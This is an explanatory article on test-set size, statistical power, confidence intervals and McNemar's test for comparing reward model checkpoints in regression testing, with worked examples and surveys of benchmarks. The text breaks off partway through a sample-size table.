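# Test-set size, statistical power and cost in reward model regression testing

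## What does a reward model regression test compare?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers of language models use the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. They also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to make a reward model, which is to copy a language model and train the copy on people's choices until it can predict which of two texts a person would pick.

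A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and, once someone has labelled it, a record of which response is better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". During training, the Bradley–Terry model (1952) converts the reward model's scores for the two responses, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a person would choose the first: exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Adding ten to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so only the difference between them is meaningful. Two reward models can therefore score on different scales, and a higher average score doesn't indicate a better reward model.

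Teams retrain their reward models as new preference data come in and as the language models they serve change. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and a drop in performance from one checkpoint to the next is a regression (unrelated to the statistical method). A regression test is a routine check for such a drop. The old and new checkpoints score the same labelled pairs, and the team counts how often each ranks the better response first, then decides whether to adopt the new checkpoint.

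A more direct test would be to train a language model with each checkpoint and compare the resulting models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) regard this as the ultimate test of a reward model, but too slow and expensive for routine development because every trial requires a full training run. Accuracy on labelled pairs is a faster, less expensive substitute, though how large a change in accuracy matters for training is a separate question.

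### From scores to accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average in which a pair counts as one if the preferred response scores strictly higher and zero otherwise, so a tie counts as a miss.

In an example from their paper, a public reward model scored three responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. A second response, identical except for the wrong word "entanglement", got 4.47. A third repeated the error at greater length and got 4.66. Pairing the correct response with each of the others gives two comparisons. The reward model ranks the first pair correctly, by 0.01 points, and the second incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

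This calculation doesn't require the model's weights. Anyone who can submit a prompt with a response and get back a score can do it, including an outside auditor. Some reward models write out which response is better instead of giving a score. For those, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) counts how often the model picks the chosen response.

A win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by several points, so a small change in scores can flip the result for a close pair. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same language model can produce different output on different hardware, or in a different batch, because rounding errors build up. For the same reason, a pair scored 4.48 and 4.47 could plausibly flip without any retraining. It makes sense to run both checkpoints on the same hardware and software.

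### The two-by-two table

Take a team whose two checkpoints are both about 80% accurate and rank 10% of pairs in opposite orders. The team wants to detect a change of 2 points in accuracy. It has 1,000 labelled pairs, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the counts come out like this:

| | Old checkpoint right | Old checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New checkpoint right** | 740 | 60 |
| **New checkpoint wrong** | 40 | 160 |

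The new checkpoint is right on 740 + 60 = 800 pairs, or 80.0%. The old one is right on 740 + 40 = 780, or 78.0%. When the team subtracts one from the other, the 740 cancels, and the 160 was never in either sum. What remains is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 points. In general the accuracy difference, written δ, is the number of pairs that only the new checkpoint gets right, minus the number that only the old one gets right, divided by the number of pairs. (Strictly, δ is the true difference over all the pairs the team might have drawn, and the table gives an estimate of it.)

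The other two cells raise or lower both scores together. If the test set had been much harder, with both models right on 400 pairs and both wrong on 500, the accuracies would have been 46% and 44%, still 2 points apart.

The 100 pairs that the two checkpoints rank differently are the disagreement pairs, and their share of the total, here 10%, is the disagreement rate, d. A preference pair has only two possible orders, so when the checkpoints disagree, exactly one is right, unless the true answer is a tie. Their accuracies on this test set therefore cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points.

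In 1947, the statistician McNemar published a test that uses only the two disagreement counts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the standard choice for comparing two classifiers on the same data. Kübler and colleagues use it to check whether compressing or speeding up a language model has damaged it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a human preference benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, also uses the test.

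Two accuracy figures do not show how many errors a new checkpoint corrected and how many it introduced. A 2-point gain on 1,000 pairs could mean that it corrected 60 errors and made 40 new ones, or that it corrected 20 and made none. The second result is far stronger evidence of a real improvement, because no new errors offset the gains. Reports of reward model accuracy usually omit these counts. *EnGRICH* (2026), which proposes a way to train reward models that write critiques, lists two rival methods at 75.16% and 75.00% on the same 1,264 pairs, a gap of two pairs. The table of results does not show whether the two models disagreed on a handful of pairs or on a hundred.

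### False alarms and missed regressions

The team's 1,000 pairs are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same source would have given somewhat different counts and a somewhat different δ, even with the same two checkpoints. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure that captures the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, over many repeated samples. That rate describes the procedure, not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this kind widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

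Sampling can lead the team to make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the test reports a change but the two checkpoints have the same true accuracy. A missed regression is a real fall in accuracy that the test fails to detect. Statistics textbooks, and toolkits such as *NLPStatTest* (2020), call these Type I and Type II errors.

If the two checkpoints are equally accurate, each disagreement pair is as likely to favour the old one as the new one, so the 100 disagreement pairs behave like 100 tosses of a fair coin. A split of 60 to 40 or more lopsided, in either direction, occurs by chance in nearly 6% of such experiments. The team accepts false alarms at most 5% of the time (the "5% level"), so the result in the table narrowly fails to count as a detected change. The 5% level is a convention, which Kübler and colleagues adopt while noting that it has no deeper meaning. If the split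 were reversed, the new checkpoint would have dropped 2 points, and the evidence for a regression would be equally weak.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The team wants 80% power for a 2-point change, which still means missing one such change in five. Card and colleagues report 80% as the usual minimum and show how quickly power falls in small samples. In their example, where 65% of all people prefer system B to system A, a survey of 100 people will detect that preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 will detect it only about 30% of the time. The surveys of 25 that do detect a difference also tend to overstate it, because only an unusually large gap can reach significance with so few answers. A team that tests on too few pairs will therefore miss most real regressions and overestimate the size of those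 it detects.

### Test sets in use

A team can run its checkpoints on several public test sets without labelling anything. The sets differ in what one record holds, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

Each item in Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. The main part has 2,985 pairs in 23 subsets. The smallest subset has 28 pairs, so each pair is worth 3.6 points of accuracy there. RewardBench also includes about 17,200 pairs from four older preference collections, which count at half weight.

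*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed the format so that most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response above all three, so guessing earns 25%. A further domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and uses its own scoring rule. The two-by-two table still works for the four-response prompts, but two checkpoints can now rank different responses first and both be wrong.

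For each prompt, RM-Bench has a chosen and a rejected answer, each written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting). Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 across 1,327 prompts. The nine comparisons for a prompt share one question and one underlying error, so they provide much less information than nine unrelated pairs would.

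The largest human-labelled set here is Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick and colleagues took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous language models. They exclude ties when they compute accuracy, so the calculation uses fewer than 16,038 votes. A second part of PPE uses correctness that can be checked instead of votes, for example whether code passes its unit tests. RMB, a set by Zhou and colleagues, has over 18,000 pairs, but its labels come from the language model GPT-4.

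| Test set | Size | One record | Parts | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 1 chosen, 1 rejected | Chat 358; Chat Hard 456; Safety 740; Reasoning 1,431 | Lambert and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 1 correct, 3 wrong (except Ties) | Factuality 475; Focus 495; Safety 450; Math 183; Precise Instruction Following 160; Ties 102 | Malik and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | Chat 129; Safety 441; Math 529; Code 228 | Liu and colleagues |
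| PPE, human votes | 16,038 | 2 responses, 1 vote | 20 language models; over 121 languages | Frick and colleagues |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 | 32 responses, each right or wrong | Knowledge, maths, science, coding, instruction following | Frick and colleagues |
| RMB, pairs | over 18,000 | 1 chosen, 1 rejected | 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios | Zhou and colleagues |

Recent papers still use these sets. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its main accuracy results on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The test sets in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) include RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, along with JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs. Specialised sets also tend to be small. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for example, has 1,331 pairs on legal questions. *DualEval* (2026) uses even smaller samples, comparing a proprietary and a public reward model on 120 to 376 human-labelled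 pairs per domain. Those two models differ by 6 to almost 17 points, but successive checkpoints of one reward model may well differ by much less.

The headline RewardBench 2 score is the plain average of six domain scores, so one prompt in Precise Instruction Following (160 prompts) moves it about three times as much as one in Focus (495 prompts). A team using the two disagreement counts therefore has to fill in the table separately for each domain, then average the differences with the benchmark's weights. In a domain of 160 prompts, a 2-point change is about three prompts.

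### What a test costs

The bill for a regression test has three parts, and they grow in different ways.

The test starts by running both checkpoints on the test set. A reward model that outputs a number has to process every response once, so 1,000 pairs and two checkpoints require 4,000 scores, or 2,000 if the team kept the old checkpoint's scores. On RM-Bench, such a model needs 7,962 scores to make all 11,943 comparisons. A reward model that reads two responses together and picks the better one needs a separate run for each comparison, and it may write at length before choosing. The model that Chen and colleagues built, for example, lists the differences between the responses, turns them into criteria and judges both responses on each criterion before it decides. Some evaluations double the number of runs by showing each pair in both orders. *EnGRICH* does this for a creative-writing set,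 so 2,480 records become 4,960 runs.

The test also needs responses for the reward model to score. Public test sets include them for free, as do a product's logs if the team has the right to use them. Generating new responses takes computing time and a lot of sorting. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues generated responses with 20 language models and used manual checks and filtering to cut about 3,000 good prompts to 1,865. The correctness part of PPE used 32 responses per prompt, 81,760 in total. Teams have to repeat this work whenever the language model changes so much that the old responses no longer resemble what the reward model will score.

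Labelling a pair means deciding which response is better, and the cost depends on who or what decides. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) groups the common test sets by where their labels come from: one person's vote, a majority vote of several people, upvotes on social media, or an automatic check of correctness. A majority vote takes several people's time for every pair. An automatic check such as a unit test costs almost nothing, but it works only for questions with a checkable answer. Each checkpoint needs its own scores, but the team can use the same labels for both checkpoints and for every later one as long as it keeps the test set.

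## How precise is a single accuracy score?

The new checkpoint's 80% accuracy comes from one sample of 1,000 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the population's average. A reward model's owners need that average because the model will score responses that nobody has labelled. If they cared only about these 1,000 pairs, there would be no sampling error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the driving theory test with a published question list as an example of that unusual case.

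The standard error follows from the way a single pair contributes to the score. If the true accuracy is p, the pair counts as 1 with probability p, which is 1 − p above the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which is p below it. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent pairs divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

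SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so in practice the measured accuracy takes its place. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 80% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.4/√n:

| Labelled pairs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% (±7.8) |
| 350 | 2.1 | 75.8% to 84.2% (±4.2) |
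| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5% to 82.5% (±2.5) |
| 16,000 | 0.3 | 79.4% to 80.6% (±0.6) |

The precision of an accuracy score depends mainly on the number of test pairs, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many. The Chat part of RewardBench has about 350 pairs, while PPE has about 16,000 human votes. The accuracy level has a smaller effect. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 points at 50% accuracy and ±1.9 points at 90%.

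So a single score on 1,000 pairs is uncertain by more than the 2-point change the team wants to detect. Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs can be more precise, because they tend to fail on the same hard pairs. The interval accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled, not for wrong labels or for differences between the test pairs and what the reward model will score in use.

### Choosing an interval formula

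The ±1.96 rule gives the normal interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few pairs or the accuracy is close to 100%. For example, if a reward model gets all 28 pairs right in RewardBench's smallest subset, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

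There are three common alternatives. The Wilson interval (1927) contains every candidate accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, with the standard error calculated from the candidate instead of the measured accuracy. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval (1934) uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the probability distribution obtained by assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updating on the test results. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given that starting assumption.

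| Method | 28 of 28 right | 80 of 100 right | 800 of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 87.8% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Wilson | 87.9% to 100% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 77.4% to 82.4% |
| Exact | 87.7% to 100% | 70.8% to 87.3% | 77.4% to 82.4% |
| Bayesian | 88.1% to 99.9% | 71.1% to 86.6% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, using true accuracies picked at random between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and it did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while exact intervals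 were wider than necessary.

Some of the simulated models had accuracies near 100% or 0%, where the normal interval performs worst. The problem remains for a reward model whose true accuracy is 80%, since the binomial probabilities give about 93% coverage with 100 pairs. At 1,000 pairs, the four methods differ by less than 0.2 points, so the choice hardly matters for the team's overall score, but it does matter for subsets. The Wilson interval is a sensible default there because Bowyer and colleagues found it reliable and SciPy, a standard Python library, computes it in one line.

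### Published intervals for reward models

Few reward model papers report confidence intervals. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reward models can identify which of two good responses suits a particular user, is an exception. It gives Wilson intervals for six reward models in three domains of 767, 989 and 1,074 pairs. The half-widths are 2.7 to 3.6 points, a little wider than ±2.5 because most of the accuracies are between 55% and 75% and one domain has well under 1,000 pairs.

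These intervals support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their ranking of the models is statistically robust, but only where the gaps between scores are large. In the arts domain, one model scores 66.7% (63.3% to 70.0%) and another 66.1% (62.7% to 69.4%). The intervals are almost the same, so they give no reason to rank one model above the other.

In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) tested eight versions of Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, on a larger sample of 5,120 RewardBench pairs. None was a trained reward model; Li scored each response by the average log-probability that the model gave to its tokens (word fragments). Accuracies ranged from 61% to 77%, and bootstrap intervals had half-widths of 1.2 to 1.3 points, in line with the formula.

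Li also computed a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any accuracy and any number of independent pairs without a bell-curve approximation. The bound for 5,120 pairs was ±1.9 points. That extra safety is expensive when a team uses the bound to plan a test:

| Target half-width | Pairs by Hoeffding's bound | Pairs by the normal formula at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 185 | 62 |
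| ±5 points | 738 | 246 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 | 1,537 |

Hoeffding's bound requires three times as many labels as the normal formula because it has to cover the worst case at every accuracy. For a reward model already known to be about 80% accurate, the normal formula is better for planning the test-set size.

In another experiment, Li drew smaller samples from the 5,120 pairs and recorded how much the accuracy varied. For the most accurate model, the full width of the interval shrank from 22 points with 50 pairs to 2.65 points with 2,000. The formula gives 3.7 points for 2,000 pairs. Most of the difference arises because Li drew pairs without replacement, so two samples of 2,000 share many pairs and agree more closely than two independent samples would. A team that tries out smaller test sets by subsampling its existing one will underestimate the error for the same reason.

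### Pairs that share a prompt or a source

All the calculations so far assume that pairs are independent, meaning that whether the reward model gets one pair right is unrelated to whether it gets another right. Preference data often violate this assumption. If two pairs share a prompt, a reward model that misinterprets the prompt is likely to fail on both. Pairs built by editing the same response share the features of that response that raise or lower its score. In the correctness part of PPE, the 32 responses to one prompt can yield as many as 256 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and each response may appear in 16 of them. Pairs can also be related less directly, through a shared document, customer or prompt template.

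Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related questions, and the formula adds a term for how they vary together:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of questions from the same cluster. The products are mostly positive and the standard error grows if the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, but if scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains.

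Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, a set of reading comprehension questions. Because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones.

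RM-Bench has the same structure, with nine comparisons for each of 1,327 prompts. At 80% accuracy, treating all 11,943 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 0.37 points. If the model always got all nine comparisons for a prompt right or all nine wrong, the standard error would be 1.10 points. The true figure should lie between the two, and the team can estimate it with Miller's formula, using the prompt as the cluster.

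A team building its own test set can plan for clustering with a rule from survey sampling, which Qiu (2026) tested in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. With V questions from each source, clustering multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if questions from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model always gets them all right or all wrong.

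Qiu ran a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems that reuses templates with different names and numbers. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

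The correlation was 0.74 for the GSM-Symbolic templates but only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks grouped by the software project they come from. If the team's 1,000 pairs came from 100 sources with ten pairs each, the ±2.5 interval would widen under the rule to about ±2.9 with SWE-bench's correlation and ±6.9 with GSM-Symbolic's. Neither value comes from preference pairs, and Qiu notes that the correlation depends on the model as well as the test, so the team has to estimate its own.

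Results from earlier checkpoints on pairs with known sources are a free way to do this. Qiu's maths results suggest using at least 15 sources, because estimates from fewer were much less reliable. Adding sources also helps more than adding pairs per source. With a correlation of 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Correcting for clusters afterwards works badly when there are few of them. When Qiu used a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 maths templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Widening the ordinary interval using a correlation from earlier data brought coverage to 93–98%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow on small test sets. Software alone doesn't solve this problem. *evalci*,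 a Python library for evaluation statistics, offers Wilson and exact intervals as well as a cluster bootstrap, but Chandrahas (2026) warns that the first two are valid only for independent items.

### Scores that average several subsets

Many benchmarks report an average of subset scores in which every subset counts equally, whatever its size. The variance of such an average is the sum of the subsets' variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. With m equally weighted subsets:

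SE(average) = (1/m) × √( SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SEₘ² )

RewardBench 2 averages six domains this way. The table applies the formula to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in Malik and colleagues' results, with an average of 84.1%.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 102 | 81.2% | 3.9 | 35% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3% | 3.7 | 33% |
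| Math | 183 | 77.6% | 3.1 | 23% |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 1.7 | 6% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | 0.6 | 1% |

The standard error of the average is 1.08 points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.1 points. The simple formula, applied to 84.1% and all 1,865 prompts, would give 0.85 points, which is about a fifth too small. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but account for 91% of the variance of the average. Doubling Precise Instruction Following with 160 new prompts would lower the standard error to 0.99 points, while doubling Focus with 495 new prompts would leave it at 1.08.

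The Ties figure is approximate because that domain's score combines accuracy with the size of the score gaps between right and wrong answers. Miller notes that the formula for right-or-wrong results tends to overstate the error when scores can take fractional values. Resampling is simpler than deriving an error formula for a scoring rule like this. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the questions within each dataset, averages across datasets, and repeats this many times to see how much the final average varies.

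### Best-of-four scoring

Outside the Ties domain, RewardBench 2's best-of-four format scores each prompt as 1 or 0, so the standard error is still √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the best-of-four accuracy and n is the number of prompts. A reward model that scores 80% on 1,000 prompts has the same 95% interval as before, ±2.5 percentage points.

A one-point change in best-of-four accuracy corresponds to a smaller change in pairwise accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 93% of the time, and its three comparisons are independent. It then ranks the correct response first on 0.93³, or about 80%, of prompts. Near that level, one extra point of pairwise accuracy adds about 2.6 points of best-of-four accuracy. The standard error of 1.25 points on 1,000 prompts therefore corresponds to about 0.48 points of pairwise accuracy. This is nearly as precise as testing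 on 3,000 independent pairs (0.47 points) and much more precise than testing on 1,000 (0.81 points).

In practice, the three comparisons within a prompt are not independent, because they all involve the same correct response. If the reward model scores that response too low, the response may lose to all three wrong ones. This dependence reduces the gain over ordinary pairs, and would eliminate it if the three comparisons always had the same outcome. For the same reason, a team that splits each prompt into three pairs should treat those pairs as a cluster.

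### Reward models that reason before judging

A reward model that outputs a number gives essentially the same score every time, apart from rounding. One that writes out its reasoning usually picks words partly at random, so it can reach different verdicts on the same pair. Its accuracy then has two sources of noise: the choice of pairs and the sampling of answers. Miller separates them by treating the result on each pair as an underlying success rate x plus random noise. If the model judges every pair K times and the team averages the results, the variance of the accuracy is

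( Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K ) / n

Running each question more times reduces only the variance between runs of the same question. In Miller's example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

A reward model with 80% accuracy probably has less to gain from repeated runs. Suppose it is always right on 70% of pairs, always wrong on 10%, and no better than a coin toss on the other 20%. The variance per pair is 0.16, of which 0.11 comes from differences between pairs and 0.05 from randomness in the model's judgments. On 1,000 pairs, one run gives ±2.5 points, while five runs and unlimited runs both give ±2.1 after rounding. The team could match the precision of unlimited runs with a single run by labelling about 455 more pairs.

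Two runs give a rough estimate of the sampling noise. If the success rate on a pair is x, two runs disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the sampling variance for that pair. The average sampling variance is therefore half the share of pairs on which the verdict flips between runs. In the example above, verdicts would flip on 10% of pairs.

That is close to the highest rate in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), in which four general language models judged pairs of responses ten times each. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. These flips largely averaged out over a whole benchmark, and most of the remaining uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a higher rate, with 21.2% of outcomes changing on an identical rerun,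 though for two closely matched models. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

A small spread between repeated runs can give false confidence. If a team runs the same test five times and reports how much the five totals vary, it has measured the sampling noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of pairs. Wang criticises published evaluations for this error. Five totals also give a poor estimate of the sampling noise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the results for each question. If the team pools the runs, 5,000 verdicts on 1,000 pairs are not 5,000 independent results, so it should average within each pair before computing the standard error.

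Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a cheaper way to reduce sampling noise. In a true-or-false example with evenly spread success rates, a temperature of zero makes the model always right on questions where its success rate was above one half and always wrong on the rest. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run was already 1/4, so it doesn't fall, and averaging more runs can no longer reduce it. For a reward model that gives its verdict without reasoning first, Miller instead suggests reading off the probability it assigns to the correct verdict, which removes the sampling noise in one run.

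Repeating runs also doesn't remove systematic errors. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) distinguishes random instability from a preference for the first response, sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between judges. A model that favours the first response will do so in every run if the order stays fixed. Ma and colleagues shuffle the order for each pair, so the preference helps on some pairs and hurts on others instead of pushing the whole score in one direction.

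## How many pairs are needed to detect a change between two checkpoints?

On the team's 1,000 pairs, the new checkpoint scored 80.0% and the old one 78.0%. Their separate 95% intervals run from 77.5% to 82.5% and from 75.4% to 80.6%. These intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether the 2-point gap could easily be chance. The intervals would separate only if the gap exceeded the sum of their half-widths, about 5 points. Even if each checkpoint had scored a different sample of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.26² + 1.31²), or 1.82 points, and a gap of 3.6 points would be significant at the 5% level.

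The separate intervals also don't account for both checkpoints scoring the same pairs. If the sample happens to contain too many hard pairs, both accuracies fall and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired analysis estimates the gap directly.

### The variance of a paired difference

For each pair, let D be +1 if only the new checkpoint is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The measured accuracy difference is the average of D over the n pairs, and the true mean of D is δ. D² equals 1 for every disagreement pair and 0 for every other pair, so its mean is d. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives

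Var(D) = d − δ²

SE = √( (d − δ²) / n )

The team has d = 0.10 and a measured difference of 0.02, so the standard error is 1.00 point and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points. The formula does not include the checkpoints' accuracy, so two checkpoints that are both 60% accurate and disagree on 10% of pairs can be compared just as precisely.

Miller writes the same quantity using the correlation, r, between the two models' results: SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B. In the team's table, r is 0.70. Setting r to zero gives the formula for separate samples and makes the variance more than three times as large.

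Pairing saves more when the two models are more alike. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing inflates the variance about fivefold for models with 50% accuracy and 10% disagreement. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five open language models and found that a paired test needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed language models with their originals and found a saving of a factor of 4.2 over 1,707 comparisons, with a range of 2.3 to 14.7 across benchmarks. Successive checkpoints of one reward model are probably closer to Singh's case than to Kotawala's.

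### McNemar's test

The two disagreement counts are b, the pairs only the new checkpoint gets right (60 in the team's table), and c, the pairs only the old one gets right (40). The exact version of McNemar's test treats the disagreement pairs as tosses of a fair coin and adds up the binomial probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. The total is the p-value, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected change at the 5% level.

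The approximate version replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. When δ is zero the standard error is √(d/n), and the team's estimate of d is (b + c)/n. Dividing the measured difference, (b − c)/n, by this standard error makes n cancel:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Software often reports z², which follows a chi-squared distribution. Two adjustments are common. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c to approximate the exact test. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value.

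| Version of the test | Result for a 60–40 split | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | sum of binomial probabilities | 0.057 |
| Approximate | z = 20/10 = 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Approximate, continuity-corrected | z = 19/10 = 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Mid-p | 0.057 − 0.011 | 0.046 |

The change on the same 1,000 pairs is therefore significant under two versions of the test and not under the other two. Versions can also disagree on much larger test sets. In Kotawala's data, two models differ by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Only the higher-scoring model is right on 295 questions, and only the other is right on 249. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054.

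Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 matched pairs. The exact test was cautious, with a false-alarm rate that averaged 2.0% at a nominal 5%. The approximate test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p and advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions, because they are cautious, which reduces their power.

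The exact test loses less power as test sets grow. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, it had a median power of 76%, compared with 79% for the approximate test. Mid-p is a reasonable default, but fixing the choice in advance matters more than which version the team chooses, because a team that chooses after seeing the counts can get whichever answer it prefers for a split like 60–40. Default settings also differ. Chandrahas's evalci library uses the exact test below 25 disagreement pairs and the continuity-corrected test above, so it would report a p-value of 0.057 for the 60–40 split.

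Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which tests only for a fall in accuracy and, when accuracy has fallen, gives half the p-value of a two-sided test. If the team's split were reversed, with 60 pairs that only the old checkpoint gets right, the one-sided p-value would be 0.028 and the test would report a regression. But the test cannot detect an improvement, and it raises false alarms about regressions twice as often as a two-sided test at the same level. The team's target of a 2-point change at the 5% level is for a two-sided test.

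### The sample-size formula

The approximate test detects a change when the measured difference exceeds z_{α/2}√(d/n), where z_{α/2} is 1.96 for the 5% level. Suppose the true difference is δ. Measured differences then scatter around δ with a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n). For 80% of them to exceed the threshold, δ must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. With z_β = 0.84, the requirement is

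δ = z_{α/2}√(d/n) + z_β√((d − δ²)/n)

and solving for n gives

n = ( z_{α/2}√d + z_β√(d − δ²) )² / δ²

Detecting a change takes 1,960 labelled pairs when d = 0.10 and δ = 0.02. The table gives the number for other cases, to three significant figures.

| Change to detect | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
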